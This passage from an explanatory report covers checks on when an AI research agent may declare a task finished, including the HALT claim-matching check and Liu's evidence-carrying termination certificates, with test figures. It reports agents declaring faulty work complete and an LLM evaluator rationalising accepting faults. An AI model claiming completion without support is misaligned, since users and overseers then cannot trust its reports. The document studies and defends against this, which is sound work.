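These tests used a small collection that always contained the answer. When the agent had to search all of Wikipedia, *HALT* found a match for every claim on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. The agent was right on 39.1% of those, compared with 10.9% overall, so it was still more likely to be right when every claim had a match. But the check never stopped the agent on most questions, so a developer would still need a budget.

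*HALT* also writes its list before the search begins and doesn't revise it, so the list won't include anything the agent only later learns the question depends on. The check doesn't look for a second evidence root either.

### Requiring proof before the agent may finish

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes a stricter check called evidence-carrying termination. The agent may declare a task complete only if it submits a certificate that links every part of its answer to results in its record. Ordinary software then checks the certificate:

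1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and that the record has not changed.
2. It checks that every required part of the answer is present.
3. It checks that each result cited exists, came from a successful call, and covers the right subject and dates.
4. It repeats any calculation and compares the outcome with the agent's answer.

If any check fails, the agent has to continue. Anthropic's separate evaluator also takes the decision to stop away from the agent, but it is a language model and can produce reasons to accept faults.

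Liu tested the method on artificial data tasks, such as looking up values, adding them and comparing periods. In 288 test cases, the work contained a planted fault, such as a missing part or a result for the wrong date. Another 36 had no fault.

| Who decides | Faulty cases accepted, of 288 | Sound cases not accepted, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declares that it is done | 252 | 0 |
| An existing rule-based critic | 252 | 0 |
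| A language model that reads the whole record | 56 | 18 |
| The certificate check | 0 | 0 |

Liu planted the kinds of fault that the software was designed to catch, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A second experiment better shows the effect on a working agent. In 66 runs that started with incomplete evidence, an existing controller let the agent finish without enough support in 40, while the certificate check let it do so in none.

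Preventing an agent from finishing does not supply the missing evidence. Across 132 runs, including some that started with complete evidence, the agent reached a supported answer in 97 with the certificate check and 92 with the controller. In the other 35 runs with the check, it hit the limit without reaching one. The check added an average of 0.9 turns, about 4,650 tokens and a quarter of a US cent per run. For most users, avoiding an unsupported answer is worth a few seconds' delay, but they need to know when the agent has failed to find a supported one.

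The certificate shows only that the answer follows from the record, so if a web page is wrong, the answer can be wrong and still pass. Liu also assumes that someone has correctly specified in advance what a complete answer needs. For the shipyard, the specification might require a headcount with a current date, in which case the software would reject the two-year-old figure. It might also require two results. The newspaper and magazine articles would meet that condition unless the specification also required separate evidence roots and the harness could identify them.
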